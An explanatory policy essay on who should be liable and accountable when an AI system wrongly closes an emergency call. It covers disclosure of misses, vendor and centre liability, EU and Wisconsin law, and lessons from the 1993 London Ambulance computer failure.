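Even when not required to, a centre should tell the caller or the family about a confirmed miss, report it to the public authority within a day, and warn other centres that use the same version of the system, since the same fault could affect their callers. Each month it can also publish the number of closed calls, how many of them reviewers listened to, and how many misses they found.

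Courts don't seem to have decided who is liable when an AI wrongly closes a call. The settled Seattle lawsuit doesn't help answer this question, because it concerned a transfer made before the live AI prompts were introduced.

Who is held responsible should depend on what went wrong. A centre should answer for its own choices, such as letting the AI close welfare checks or setting its threshold too high. A vendor should answer for software that didn't work as promised or changed without notice. Blaming the call-takers on shift would make little sense, because they never heard the caller.

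A bereaved family can't be expected to work out which of these happened, so the public body that runs the line should compensate them first and then recover the money from the vendor if the software was at fault. To be able to recover it, the public body needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep the recording, the transcript, the software version and the reason the AI closed the call.

The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A caller injured by a defective system will also be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence.

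A Wisconsin bill would generally protect 911 centres and dispatchers from lawsuits over transferring a caller to 988, according to BillTrack50's *WI AB309* (2025), which lists it as in committee. Protecting transfers is reasonable because it removes a reason to keep a caller who needs a different service. Giving the same protection to calls that an AI closes would discourage centres from passing callers on to someone who can help, because they would save money on each closed call and generally could not be sued if closing it was a mistake.

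A centre also needs to settle who inside the organisation is responsible before the AI goes live. Bottomley told Parliament that the London inquiry had found failures on all sides (Hansard, 1993). The ambulance board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned and accepted responsibility for its failure. But he argued that the board had acted properly in questioning managers, who had assured it that the system and staff were ready (Learning on Screen, *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash*, 1993). A centre can avoid some of this confusion by having one named person sign a statement before each stage that lists the open faults and the evidence that the AI has met the condition for moving on.
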